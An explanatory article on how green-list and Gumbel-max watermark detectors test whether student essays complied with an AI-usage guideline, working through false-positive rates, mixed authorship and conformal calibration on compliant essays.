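# Testing with green and red list watermarks whether a text obeyed an AI-usage policy

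## How the green-token test works, and why permitted AI help upsets it

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the word choices of a language model. The company that runs the model produces the pattern with a secret key, and whoever holds the key can later test a document for it. Readers see ordinary prose. Where several words would be acceptable, the model slightly favours those that the key singles out, as *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) explains, and a detector with the same key counts how often the favoured words turn up. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now use such watermarks in commercial products, according to Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*

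The usual test distinguishes text made with the key from text made without it, which suits an institution that bans AI text altogether. Many teachers and editors have a milder guideline, under which AI may, for example, correct grammar but not supply content. A text is compliant if it was produced within the guideline, and a violation if it had more AI help than the guideline allows or help of another kind. Since a compliant text may well contain the watermark, the usual test can flag an author who did nothing wrong. How often this happens depends on the details of the watermarking scheme, which are easiest to follow in the scheme built on green and red word lists.

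### Marking the text

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and the vocabulary often holds 50,000 or more. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. Because the draw is random, a watermark can use a hidden rule to change the probabilities without spoiling the sentence.

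In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to bias the random choice of each token. Before each step, the software feeds the preceding token into a hash function, which converts it into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token. This number seeds a random number generator, which assigns a share γ (gamma) of the vocabulary to a green list and the rest to a red list. The software adds a constant δ (delta) to the score of every green token, leaves the red scores unchanged, and then applies softmax and draws a token as before.

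In the private version of the scheme, the hash function takes a secret key and one or more preceding tokens. The split between green and red tokens changes with those preceding tokens, so "river" might be green after "the" and red after "a". The holder of the key can rebuild every list from the finished text, without the model or the prompt.

The same paper began with a harsher rule that barred red tokens outright. With half the vocabulary red, a person who didn't know the rule would write T tokens with no red ones with probability 1/2^T, which is already tiny after a dozen tokens. But the rule also barred words that the text required. The word after "Barack" is nearly always "Obama", and half the time the rule would forbid it. Adding δ to the scores of green tokens is gentler, because a red word that scores far above the alternatives still scores highest. *Provable Robust Watermarking for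 AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) later simplified the scheme by using the same green list at every position. This version survives editing better, but an outsider can more easily work out which words are green.

The strength of the nudge follows from the softmax function. Let g be the total probability of the green tokens before the nudge. Adding δ to a score multiplies that token's weight by e^δ, so the probability that the next token is green becomes

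μ = g·e^δ / (1 − g + g·e^δ)

With g = 0.5 and δ = 2, green tokens get about 7.4 times their original weight, and μ is 0.88. A writer without the key picks a green token half the time. The detector relies only on the gap between 0.88 and 0.5, accumulated over many tokens.

The Gumbel-max watermark, the main comparison scheme in experiments on usage rules, has no green list. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign every token a random number r between 0 and 1, and the model outputs the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is that token's probability. The detector recomputes r for each token in the text and checks whether the values are higher than expected by chance.

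### Why predictable words carry little of the mark

The figure of 0.88 holds when green tokens start with half the probability. The random split makes this true on average, but at a single step g can be anywhere between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 or 1 whenever one token has nearly all the probability, as "Obama" does after "Barack". If "Obama" is green, g is already close to 1 and the nudge can barely raise it. If "Obama" is red, g is close to 0, and multiplying the green tokens' very small weight by 7.4 leaves it small. Either way the model outputs "Obama", which is as likely to be green as red, just as it would be if a human had written it.

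Entropy measures how open the choice of the next token is. The table below applies the formula, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, to four levels of entropy. The left-hand column gives the probability of the most likely token, and the remaining probability is assumed to be spread thinly over many other tokens, half of them green.

| Probability of the likeliest token | Chance of green if that token is green | Chance of green if that token is red | Average |
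|---|---|---|---|
| Very small (many equal candidates) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.52 |

In the last row, the watermark has almost disappeared. The detector would score a passage made up of such steps about the same as one written by a person.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used this relation to derive a lower bound on the expected number of green tokens. They measured openness with what they called spike entropy, S = Σ p_k / (1 + c·p_k), where the p_k are the token probabilities and c is a constant that depends on γ and δ (0.76 in this example). In a text of n tokens, the expected number of green ones is at least n·μ·S, with S averaged over the text and μ taken at g = γ. When a single token holds all the probability, the bound drops to γn, which is what a writer without the key would produce on average. When the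 probability spreads evenly over the whole vocabulary, the bound approaches 0.88n. About 500 passages of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, had an average S of 0.807. The bound for these passages is 142.2 green tokens per passage, and the measured average was 159.5.

Newer schemes show the same dependence on entropy. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) plots entropy against the expected green ratio for three of them and finds a strong positive association in each. The ratio falls towards its baseline as entropy drops.

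For usage rules, the kind of help matters as much as the amount. A model that corrects only grammar copies most of the writer's sentence, and each copied token is nearly certain. A model that expands a paragraph has many plausible next tokens at almost every step. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the same point about editing in *Watermark in the Classroom*: a larger set of possible edits means higher entropy and therefore a stronger watermark. Light help therefore usually leaves a watermark, though a faint one.

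### Testing a text under a complete ban

Suppose a teacher forbids all AI text, and the only model students can access watermarks its text. The teacher wants to know whether a given essay complies with the ban.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that only strong evidence should overturn. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' null hypothesis was that the text was "generated with no knowledge of the red list rule". In the current formal version, given by Dao and colleagues, the null hypothesis is that the text and the key are statistically independent, and the alternative is that they are dependent. A student who obeyed the ban had no contact with the key, so the essay satisfies the null hypothesis even if its style is odd or formulaic. This is the method's main advantage over classifiers that guess from style.

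The detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. Call the count G and the number of tokens n. If the null hypothesis is true, each token is green with probability γ, so G should be close to γn, with a standard deviation of √(nγ(1−γ)). The z-score expresses the surplus in standard deviations:

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1−γ))

With γ = 0.5, an essay of 300 tokens written without the key should have about 150 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √75, or 8.66. If the detector finds 170, the surplus of 20 gives a z of about 2.3. The watermark p-value is the probability that a text written without the key would have at least this many green tokens. Under the normal approximation, it is 0.010.

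The normal distribution only approximates the distribution of the green-token count. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) found the approximation unreliable for short or repetitive texts, especially at the very low error rates needed for an accusation. They replaced it with the exact binomial probability, P(X ≥ G), where X is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability γ. For 170 green tokens out of 300, the exact value is about 0.012. The normal approximation gives nearly the same value here, but the two diverge further out in the tail.

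The teacher fixes a threshold in advance and flags every text whose p-value falls below it. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of texts flagged among those that satisfy the null hypothesis. With a threshold of 0.05 it should be at most 5 percent, though Dao and colleagues stress that for most schemes this limit holds on average over randomly drawn keys, not for each key. The power is the share of violations that the test flags. The example essay is flagged at a threshold of 0.05, which requires at least 165 green tokens out of 300, but not at 0.01. It also passes easily under the rule z > 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues favoured, which requires at least 185 green tokens to flag a text and corresponds to an FPR of about 3 in 100,000.

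A p-value of 0.01 means that about ten in a thousand essays written without the key would have a p-value that low or lower. It does not mean that the student has a 1 percent probability of being innocent.

Even under the strict rule, the test usually catches a text written entirely by the model. In the original experiments, with γ = 0.5 and about 200 tokens, the test at z > 4 caught 98.4 percent of the watermarked passages when δ was 2, and 76.7 percent when δ was 1. Low entropy explains most of the misses at δ = 2. Two of the detected passages printed in the paper, which continue news articles about a pop group and about Google, have z-scores of 12.73 and 11.88. A hockey report full of dates and times in a fixed format scores only 2.40, and a football story that the model had apparently memorised scores −1.13, which means it has slightly fewer green tokens than chance would give. The order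 of the tokens' colours does not affect these scores, because each token contributes only its colour and the total count contains all the information, as He, Shang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*.

### Counting a repeated phrase once

The binomial calculation assumes that each token's chance of being green is independent of the other tokens. Repetition breaks that assumption because the same preceding token always produces the same green list. If "change" is green after "climate" once, it is green after "climate" every time.

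If a human-written essay of 300 tokens contains "climate change" 12 times and the key happens to make that pair green, the essay has an expected 156 green tokens instead of 150. Its z-score rises by 0.7 because the detector counts one random color assignment 12 times. If the pair is red, the z-score falls by the same amount. Essays naturally repeat the vocabulary of their subject, and students who answer the same question repeat the same vocabulary.

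The test does much worse on formatted text. Fernandez and colleagues print a Wikipedia entry on a genus of insects that contains a long list, with the same line breaks and symbols repeated throughout. No watermarked model helped write the entry, yet on 256 tokens the green-list test gives it a p-value of 10^−21, which taken at face value would be overwhelming evidence of AI use.

The remedy is to score each distinct combination of preceding tokens and current token once and skip any repeats. Skipped tokens count as neither green nor red and do not increase n. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested this in the original paper, and Fernandez and colleagues later measured its effect. They cut 100,000 Wikipedia texts in several languages to 256 tokens each and tested them with ten different keys, which gave a million results for text without a watermark. The z-test flagged far more of them than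 expected from its thresholds. The exact binomial test reduced this excess, and counting each combination once eliminated it, except for a slight excess in the variant with one fixed green list. Dao and colleagues run the green-list test in this corrected form.

Some dependence can still remain. Certain word sequences are common in ordinary language, and a key that happens to colour many of them green will lower p-values across a whole collection of texts. For this reason, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, tried 50 candidate keys and kept the one whose p-values on unwatermarked text came closest to the expected pattern.

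### When the model writes only part of the text

Now let the teacher relax the ban and allow the model to supply a share ε (epsilon) of the tokens. The student's own tokens are green with probability γ and the model's with probability μ. Together they give an expected green share of

(1 − ε)γ + εμ = γ + ε(μ − γ)

Take ε = 0.1 and μ = 0.88, with γ still at 0.5. The expected green share is 0.538. To the eye that is hardly different from one half, and in a short text the detector cannot tell the difference either. But the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to n, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of n. The expected z-score is therefore

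ε(μ − γ)√n / √(γ(1−γ))

At 400 tokens, the expected number of green tokens is 215 instead of 200, and z is about 1.5. At 1,600 tokens, it is 861 instead of 800, and z is about 3.0. Making the text four times as long doubles the score, even though the student followed the same rule and used the model in the same proportion.

With a threshold of 0.05, the normal approximation gives a compliant text of this kind a 19 percent chance of being flagged at 100 tokens, 45 percent at 400 and 92 percent at 1,600. A student who wrote without the model would face a chance of about 5 percent at every length. A stricter threshold postpones the problem to longer texts. Under the rule z > 4, the compliant text's chance of being flagged is below 1 percent at 400 tokens, but 17 percent at 1,600 and 50 percent at about 2,760.

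Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, derived the same relation for the opposite purpose, to catch people who disguise AI text. They showed that a text with even a slight excess of green tokens crosses any chosen threshold once it is long enough. If each token is more likely to be green than chance by a relative margin r, the length required is z²(1−γ) / (r²γ). They also tested human-written documents in which pasted watermarked fragments made up 10 or 25 percent of the text. Detection was harder than with pure AI text, but it improved steadily as the documents grew. This sensitivity is useful for finding hidden AI text, but where the guideline permits a tenth of the text to come from the model, it leads to accusations against people who complied.

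Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, use the same mixture of two kinds of tokens, where ε is the share of token scores that still carry the mark. This can be smaller than the share of words that came from the language model. If the green list depends on the preceding m tokens, a student who replaces one word of the model's output changes up to m + 1 scores, those of the new word and of the m words after it, whose green lists no longer match. If a student reworks every sentence of a machine draft, the essay may therefore have a low ε even though most of its content came from the model.

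Grammar correction causes another problem for the formula. The student usually pastes in a whole essay and gets a whole essay back, so every token literally comes from the model. But most of those tokens were nearly certain, so their chance of being green barely exceeds γ. The result can be described as either a small ε with a high μ or a large ε with a μ close to γ. The green count depends only on the product ε(μ − γ), so it cannot distinguish a little free writing from a lot of faithful copying.

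When a model rewrites existing text, the watermark is stronger if the task allows more freedom in wording. In the 2025 study of rephrasing, Fernandez and colleagues had models paraphrase human-written books and encyclopedia articles with a watermark switched on, and the mark was strong. It was weak on computer code, because few rewordings would keep the program working.

### The key, the use of AI and the guideline

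People discussing such results often conflate three questions: whether this key influenced the text, whether any AI did, and whether the author broke the guideline. Four essays written under a rule that allows only grammar correction show how the answers can differ.

| Essay | This key played a part | Some AI played a part | The author broke the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student wrote alone | No | No | No |
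| Watermarked model corrected the grammar | Yes | Yes | No |
| Watermarked model wrote the essay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unwatermarked model wrote the essay | No | Yes | Yes |

The green-token test checks only whether the key influenced the text, which can happen in unusual ways. A student who has not used AI can still bring in the watermark by copying a paragraph from a website, if a watermarked model wrote it. A model can also pick up traces of a key from its training data. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained a model on instruction data, only 5 percent of which came from a watermarked model, and detected the key's influence with a p-value below 10^−5. But they needed direct access to the trained model and specially chosen passages. The ordinary test detected almost nothing in the model's plain output, so such traces are unlikely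 to get a single essay flagged.

A very low p-value is good evidence that a watermarked model helped produce the text. A high p-value is weak evidence of anything, because text from an unwatermarked model, or from a model with another company's key, satisfies the null hypothesis just as human writing does. Zhao and colleagues describe a watermark's purpose as establishing whether a text comes from one specific model. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) supports this with experiments in which watermark tests did very well when they matched the scheme that had produced the text, but much less well at telling human writing from unwatermarked AI text. Many papers nevertheless write the null hypothesis as "the text is human-written". This wording does no harm when calculating a p-value, since a human writer cannot know the key, but it misleads anyone who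 takes a high p-value as proof of human authorship.

The ordinary p-value tests whether the watermark key played a part in a text, but whether the author broke the guideline depends on what the guideline permits. Xie and colleagues simulated a course that allows AI to correct grammar. Of the essays that people had written without help, 4 percent had watermark p-values below 0.05, close to the 5 percent expected by chance. Of the essays with permitted grammar correction, 25.5 percent did. The detector was right that the key had played a part in those essays, but as a test of whether students had followed the rule, it had a false-positive rate of about one in four on grammar-corrected essays.

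A teacher could look for a lower threshold, but no formula gives one. For text written without the key, γ and the number of tokens determine how the green count varies from one text to the next, and the teacher knows both. For compliant text, the count also depends on δ, on how much the model changed, and on how evenly the model's probabilities were spread over the possible tokens at each step. The teacher can't see those probabilities, and so needs a set of texts known to be compliant. The teacher can then rank the new text's watermark p-value among theirs. Statisticians express this rank as a conformal p-value.

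## A rule that allows grammar correction: calibrating the test on compliant essays

Xie and colleagues tested the effect of permitted grammar correction on 200 essays answering one exam question, on whether broad knowledge is better than specialisation. They scored each essay twice, first as its author wrote it and then after Phi-4-mini, a small open model, had corrected its grammar with the Gumbel-max watermark switched on. The correction raised the number of essays below the 0.05 threshold from 8 to 51, about a quarter of the total.

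An instructor cannot find a better threshold by looking at the scores of a whole class. Xie and colleagues drew a histogram of watermark p-values for 100 simulated submissions, 50 corrected for grammar only and 50 edited more heavily, and asked readers to choose a cutoff. A second copy of the histogram, with the two groups coloured differently, shows how hard the choice is. A seminar of 12 students would produce too few scores for a useful histogram.

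### A null hypothesis about the guideline

Xie and colleagues replace the usual null hypothesis, that the text is independent of the key, with the hypothesis that the submission complies with the guideline. In the rest of this section, the FPR therefore means the share of compliant texts that the test flags.

The test does not specify an alternative hypothesis, because no teacher could list in advance every request that would break a grammar-only rule. A student might ask for smoother transitions, a missing paragraph or the whole essay, and each request leaves a watermark of a different strength. The test therefore needs only a description of compliant texts, and it flags a text whose watermark is unusually strong compared with theirs.

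Some violations will get through. If a student asks for more help than the rule allows but the essay's watermark signal is no stronger than that of many compliant essays, the test gives no grounds to flag it. Xie and colleagues accept this because they hold that a signal statistically indistinguishable from permitted use should not lead to an accusation. An essay from a model without a watermark will usually pass too, as it does under the ordinary test.

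### Ranking a new essay among compliant ones

Suppose the teacher has n compliant essays, the calibration set, with watermark p-values s₁ to sₙ. A new essay arrives with watermark p-value s. Its conformal p-value is

û(s) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≤ s) / (n + 1)

A low watermark p-value means a strong mark, so the formula counts the compliant essays whose mark is at least as strong as the new one's. The extra 1 stands for the new essay itself. The teacher chooses a target α, such as 0.05, and flags the essay if û(s) ≤ α.

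Take nine compliant essays with these watermark p-values, sorted from lowest to highest:

0.008, 0.03, 0.09, 0.19, 0.27, 0.31, 0.45, 0.62, 0.74

Two of the nine calibration scores are below 0.05, although every author followed the rule. The teacher then receives the essay from the earlier example, with 170 green tokens out of 300 and an exact watermark p-value of 0.012. Only one calibration score, 0.008, is at or below 0.012, so the conformal p-value is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. The ordinary test at 0.05 would flag this essay, even though a watermark this strong is not unusual among essays with permitted corrections.

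A second essay has a watermark p-value of 0.0000001. None of the nine calibration essays has a p-value that low, so the second essay's conformal p-value is (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1. This is the lowest conformal p-value possible with nine calibration essays, however strong the watermark.

### Why the ranking limits false accusations

The proof assumes only that the n calibration scores and the score of a new compliant essay are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Someone who saw the n + 1 values without labels could not tell which belonged to the new essay. The scores of essays drawn independently from one population of compliant essays satisfy this assumption.

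Sort the n + 1 scores from lowest to highest and let R be the position of the new essay. If no two scores are equal, exchangeability makes every position from 1 to n + 1 equally likely. The number of calibration scores at or below the new one is R − 1, so the conformal p-value equals R/(n + 1). The test flags the essay when R/(n + 1) ≤ α, which happens when R is at most k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Since k of the n + 1 equally likely positions lead to a flag,

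P(flag, if the essay is compliant) = k / (n + 1) ≤ α

Two essays of the same length can have equal scores, because the detector counts whole green-list tokens. The formula treats a calibration score equal to the student's as at least as strong, so a tie can only raise the conformal p-value, which favours the student.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) derives the same result for the general problem of testing whether a new data point is an outlier. It also explains that p-values of this form need the 1 in the numerator and the denominator because they could otherwise be exactly zero even when the null hypothesis is true. In the example with nine essays, a compliant tenth essay has a one in ten chance of being the lowest, and if it is, the formula without the 1 would give it a p-value of zero.

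The argument does not depend on δ, the entropy of the text or the shape of the score distribution, none of which the teacher can know. The watermark p-value need not be accurate either, because only the order of the scores matters. But the new essay must resemble the calibration essays in everything that affects the score. For example, a longer compliant text tends to have a lower watermark p-value, so calibrating on 400-word essays gives no guarantee for a term paper.

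With n calibration essays, the lowest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1). A test at 0.05 can flag an essay only if this value is no more than 1/20, so the teacher needs at least 19 calibration essays. A test at 0.01 needs at least 99. The ordinary test with the rule z > 4 flags about 3 in 100,000 texts written without the key, and matching that rate would take more than 30,000 calibration essays. Xie and colleagues' results include calibration sets of 5 and 15, which are too small for a test at 0.05. The standard test flagged nothing with either, so both its FPR and its power were zero.

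### The simulated classes

For large classes, Xie and colleagues used TOEFL11, a collection of essays from an English exam for non-native speakers. The Linguistic Data Consortium published it as the *ETS Corpus of Non-Native Written English* (2014), with 12,100 essays on eight topics, 1,100 for each of 11 native languages. Candidates take the exam by computer in a secure test centre, and the collection appeared years before ChatGPT, so the originals are safe examples of writing without AI. Xie and colleagues kept 8,884 essays of 250 to 400 words, averaging 321. They used a smaller set of essays by native speakers for the experiments on small classes and mixed groups.

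A model then edited each essay according to one of seven prompts:

| Prompt | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Correct spelling and grammar only, and leave wording and style alone |
| 2 | Correct grammar, spelling and awkward sentences, and keep the writer's voice |
| 3 | Improve clarity by reordering or rephrasing within paragraphs, without adding or cutting content |
| 4 | Assess the logical flow and repair gaps in the reasoning, keeping wording and structure as far as possible |
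| 5 | Improve readability and clarity, keeping the wording as far as possible |
| 6 | Improve transitions and flow, without new content or examples |
| 7 | Expand the essay to complete it, using the exam question and the student's text as a starting point |

A teacher could plausibly allow any one of the first six prompts, and the study tried each in turn as the guideline. It used prompt 7 only as a violation. For example, if the guideline permits prompt 1, an essay edited with prompt 1 is compliant and essays edited with prompts 2 to 7 are violations.

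Some violations barely change the essay, as may happen when a good writer asks for better transitions. So Xie and colleagues compared each edited essay with its original using BLEU, a measure of how many words and word pairs two texts share. They called a violation clear if its score was lower than the permitted edit would have given and below a 5 percent cutoff for the test set. They called the others "suspect" and left them out when measuring power. In one illustration, 565 of 1,024 essays edited against the rule were clear violations. A real teacher cannot make this distinction, because it requires the student's original draft.

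The study used two open models, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, and two watermarks, Gumbel-max and the green and red lists. For the lists, γ was 0.5 and δ was 2. Both watermarks depended on the preceding four tokens. The software divided the model's scores by a temperature of 0.7 before applying softmax. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the most likely tokens, which lowers entropy and makes the text harder to watermark.

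For each of the eight topics, the researchers set aside 200 essays and drew 30, 50 or all 200 as the calibration set. They edited these with the permitted prompt and recorded the watermark p-values. The remaining 492 to 1,076 essays on each topic formed the test set. The FPR was the share of these essays flagged after the permitted edit, and the power was the share of clear violations flagged. The researchers set the target FPR to 0.05 and repeated every experiment with five random draws of the calibration set.

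### What the guarantee means for one teacher

The 5 percent limit is an average over random draws of both the compliant essay being tested and the compliant essays in the calibration set. But a teacher collects one calibration set and may use it for years. If that set contains unusually few strongly marked essays, the cutoff will be too low, and the test will wrongly flag more than 5 percent of compliant essays for as long as the teacher uses it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, call such calibration sets "unlucky" and show how the FPR varies from one set to another.

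The test flags a new essay when its score is below the k-th lowest calibration score, with k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ as before. For a given calibration set, the FPR is the share of all compliant essays that score below this cutoff. If the scores vary continuously and the essays are independent, this share follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution across calibration sets, like the k-th smallest of n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its mean is k/(n + 1), which agrees with the rank argument.

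With 30 calibration essays, k is 1, and the test flags an essay only if its mark is stronger than those of all 30. The true FPR exceeds 5 percent if none of the 30 is among the most strongly marked 5 percent of compliant essays. This has a probability of 0.95³⁰, or 21 percent. The table gives the corresponding figures for four sizes of calibration set.

| Calibration essays | k | Average FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
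|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 5.0% | 38% | 14% |
| 30 | 1 | 3.2% | 21% | 4% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9% | 28% | 3% |
| 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 45% | 0.4% |

The averages rise and fall as n grows because k has to be a whole number. Between 19 and 38 essays k stays at 1, so each additional essay makes the test stricter. At 39 k becomes 2 and the average returns to exactly 5 percent. With 200 essays the true rate is above 5 percent almost half the time, but rarely by much, because its standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for 30 essays.

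Xie and colleagues' measurements agree closely with these predictions. For 30 calibration essays, they report 24 false-positive rates, one for each combination of six guidelines, two models and two watermarks. The rates range from 2.3 to 4.3 percent and average 3.1, against a predicted 3.2. Each rate is an average over 40 calibration sets, five for each of the eight topics. Averaging over 40 sets should reduce the standard deviation from 3.1 points to about 0.5, which is roughly the spread among the 24 rates. A single teacher with one calibration set would therefore face much more variation than the published range shows.

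One result comes from a single calibration set of 50 essays. With prompt 1 as the guideline, the test flagged 48 of 1,024 compliant essays, an FPR of 4.69 percent. The predicted average is 3.9 percent. A different draw of 50 essays would have had a 26 percent chance of giving an FPR below 2 percent and an 8 percent chance of giving one above 8 percent, so 4.69 percent is unremarkable.

In the study, the average FPR also moved towards 5 percent as the calibration set grew from 30 essays to 200. Most of this movement comes from rounding k down. The real benefits of a larger set are a more reliable cutoff and, as the power results show, a test that catches more violations.

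A teacher who wants a guarantee about one particular calibration set can get it with a stricter cutoff. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) proposes working backwards through the Beta distribution to find the least strict cutoff that meets the target with a chosen level of confidence. The paper is about binary classifiers, but the calculation is the same for essays. If the teacher wants to be 90 percent confident that the true FPR is no more than 5 percent, then with 200 calibration essays the cutoff moves from the tenth lowest score to the sixth, and the average FPR drops to 3.0 percent. With 50 essays, it moves from the second lowest score to the lowest. With 30, no cutoff is strict enough, and the teacher would need at least 45 essays to flag anyone.

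Bates and colleagues offer a stronger version that holds for every threshold at once, so the teacher does not have to choose α beforehand. It raises all the small p-values. In their example with 1,000 calibration points and 90 percent confidence, a conformal p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the lowest possible value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. Stricter cutoffs and larger p-values both let more violations through, and the increase is greatest for teachers who have few essays.

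### Where compliant essays come from

All of this requires essays known to be compliant. Xie and colleagues suggest two sources. One is a teacher who has set the same assignment for years and may still have essays from before AI tools became common. The teacher can run these through the watermarked model with the permitted prompt and send the results to the detector. There is little doubt that students wrote these essays themselves, but the AI help is the teacher's simulation of what students do. The model must also be the one students use, because different models leave watermarks of different strength after the same request.

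The other source is recent work by students who followed the guideline. The AI help in these essays is real, but compliance is hard to establish. The study mentions record-tracking, auditing tools and honour-code statements, which differ a good deal in how much they can prove. A writing program that records keystrokes, revisions and pauses gives better evidence than a signed statement. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that the patterns of natural composition are largely missing or look very different when someone pastes in a generated essay or types it out from another screen.

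Recent essays raise another difficulty, because a rule that allows grammar correction does not require it. Some compliant students will have used no AI, and few of their essays will have low watermark p-values. If these students make up half of the calibration set and half of the class, the 5 percent limit still holds for compliant students as a whole. But nearly all the false accusations will fall on students who used the permitted help, and their FPR could approach 10 percent. Calibrating only on corrected essays avoids this. It also protects students who used no AI. A quarter of corrected essays have p-values below 0.05, so a cutoff that flags one in twenty of them must be well below 0.05, and an essay written without the key falls below such a cutoff less than 5 percent of the time.

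Relying on honour-code statements will let some violations into the calibration set. This usually makes the test too cautious, as *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows with a proof and experiments on nine datasets. Violations tend to have strong watermarks, so they get the lowest scores and push the cutoff down. With 50 calibration essays, the cutoff is the second-lowest score, so two essays written entirely by the watermarked model would be enough to lower it to their own level. The test would then miss most milder violations.

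The proof assumes that violations generally look more suspicious than compliant texts. This assumption can fail with watermarks, because a student who has an unwatermarked model write the essay breaks the rule without leaving a watermark. If such essays get into a calibration set meant for corrected essays, they lower the watermark evidence needed for an accusation, and the test accuses more of the students who used only the permitted help. If a fifth of the calibration essays were unwatermarked violations, the false positive rate for compliant students could rise from 5 percent to about 6.

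Bashari and colleagues found that cleaning the set by discarding the most extreme points, here the essays with the strongest marks, can push the FPR well above its target, because some of those points are legitimate. They propose instead investigating a limited number of the most suspicious cases, for instance 50, and removing only those that turn out to be violations. For a teacher, this would mean looking at drafts of the most suspicious essays, or talking to the students who wrote them, before deciding which to exclude.

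Xie and colleagues acknowledge that gathering and maintaining such a collection may be too much for one teacher. They expect that universities' technical staff would have to help, or that a commercial service would do the work. They also advise teachers to treat a flag as one piece of evidence and consider it alongside the student's history and circumstances.

### Finished essays and essays in progress

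In the simulation, a model edits a finished essay once. Students often edit in several rounds, perhaps correcting a paragraph, rewriting it, correcting it again the next day and running the whole essay through a grammar tool before handing it in. Xie and colleagues list the single edit as a limitation of the study and leave the effect of repeated editing on the watermark to future research.

Each further pass gives the watermarked model another chance to choose between acceptable wordings, which may strengthen the watermark. Rewriting by hand weakens it.

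If repeated correction strengthens the watermark, students who check their grammar at every stage would have lower watermark p-values than calibration essays that went through the model once. The test would flag these students more than 5 percent of the time even though they had only asked for grammar correction. If rewriting by hand weakens the watermark more than repeated correction strengthens it, the test would flag fewer compliant students than intended and miss more violations. The measured rates of 2.3 to 4.3 percent don't show which effect is larger, because the test essays went through the same single edit as the calibration essays and were exchangeable with them by design. A teacher could get closer to real conditions by having a group of students write under observation, with the permitted tool available throughout, and using their essays for calibration. A test at 0.05 would need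 at least 19 of these students, working on the same or a very similar assignment.

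## How detection changes with the guideline, the model and the watermark

Calibration limits how often the test accuses compliant students, but it does not guarantee how many violations the test will catch. With 30 calibration essays, Xie and colleagues report power ranging from 5.4 to 99.9 percent, while the share of compliant essays flagged hardly changes. Nearly all of the variation in power comes from which help the teacher permits, which model the student uses, and how that model's watermark works.

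### Which violations enter the power figure

The power figures cover only clear violations, those that changed the essay substantially according to its BLEU score. For example, if a student writes "the students has many choice in life" and the model returns "the students have many choices in life", five of the seven words and two of the six word pairs in the corrected sentence also occur in the original. Xie and colleagues gave words and word pairs equal weight, so the standard formula takes the geometric mean of the two fractions, which is 0.49. An unchanged sentence scores 1.

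The researchers set the "suspect" essays aside. They also dropped any pairing of guideline and violation in which clear violations numbered fewer than 30 or made up less than 5 percent of the essays. They reasoned that most professors would care mainly about clear violations, because a student whose essay barely changed may still have done the work.

Counting only clear violations is fair when deciding what deserves punishment, but it overstates how often the test detects violations overall. The watermark tends to be stronger the more a model rewrites, so this selection removes the violations that are hardest to detect. For one type of violation, the reported power is 41 percent. If only half of such violations were clear, and the test flagged the other half no more often than compliant essays, at about 3 percent, it would catch 22 percent of all violations of that type.

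BLEU also measures how much the wording changed, which is a poor guide to how serious the change was. If a model adds a decisive 30-word argument to a 300-word essay, at least 91 percent of the words in the new version still match the original. The study could have classed that essay only as suspect, although the student had broken the rule against new content.

### Four combinations of rule and violation

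The table shows power with 30 calibration essays from the same group of non-native writers.

| Permitted help | Help the student used | Phi, Gumbel-max | Phi, green/red lists | Qwen, Gumbel-max | Qwen, green/red lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction | Full expansion | 99.9% | 97.1% | 91.0% | 88.7% |
| Grammar correction | Awkward sentences also rewritten | 41.0% | 31.9% | 27.0% | 23.4% |
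| Logical-flow revision | Full expansion | 85.8% | 66.7% | 21.6% | 22.0% |
| Transition polishing | Full expansion | 67.8% | 43.9% | 12.3% | 12.6% |

Power depends on how much the strength of the mark overlaps between violations and compliant essays. As a rough model, suppose that this strength follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. A violation is flagged only if its mark is stronger than those of all 30 calibration essays. The chance of this is 17 percent if the two averages are one standard deviation apart, 49 percent at two, 80 percent at three and 96 percent at four. In this model, the 41.0 percent in the second row corresponds to a distance of about 1.8 standard deviations, and the 12.3 percent in the last row to about 0.75.

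The curves in the first row hardly touch because entropy is low in grammar correction and high in expansion. Expansion also usually makes the text longer, which gives the detector more tokens to count.

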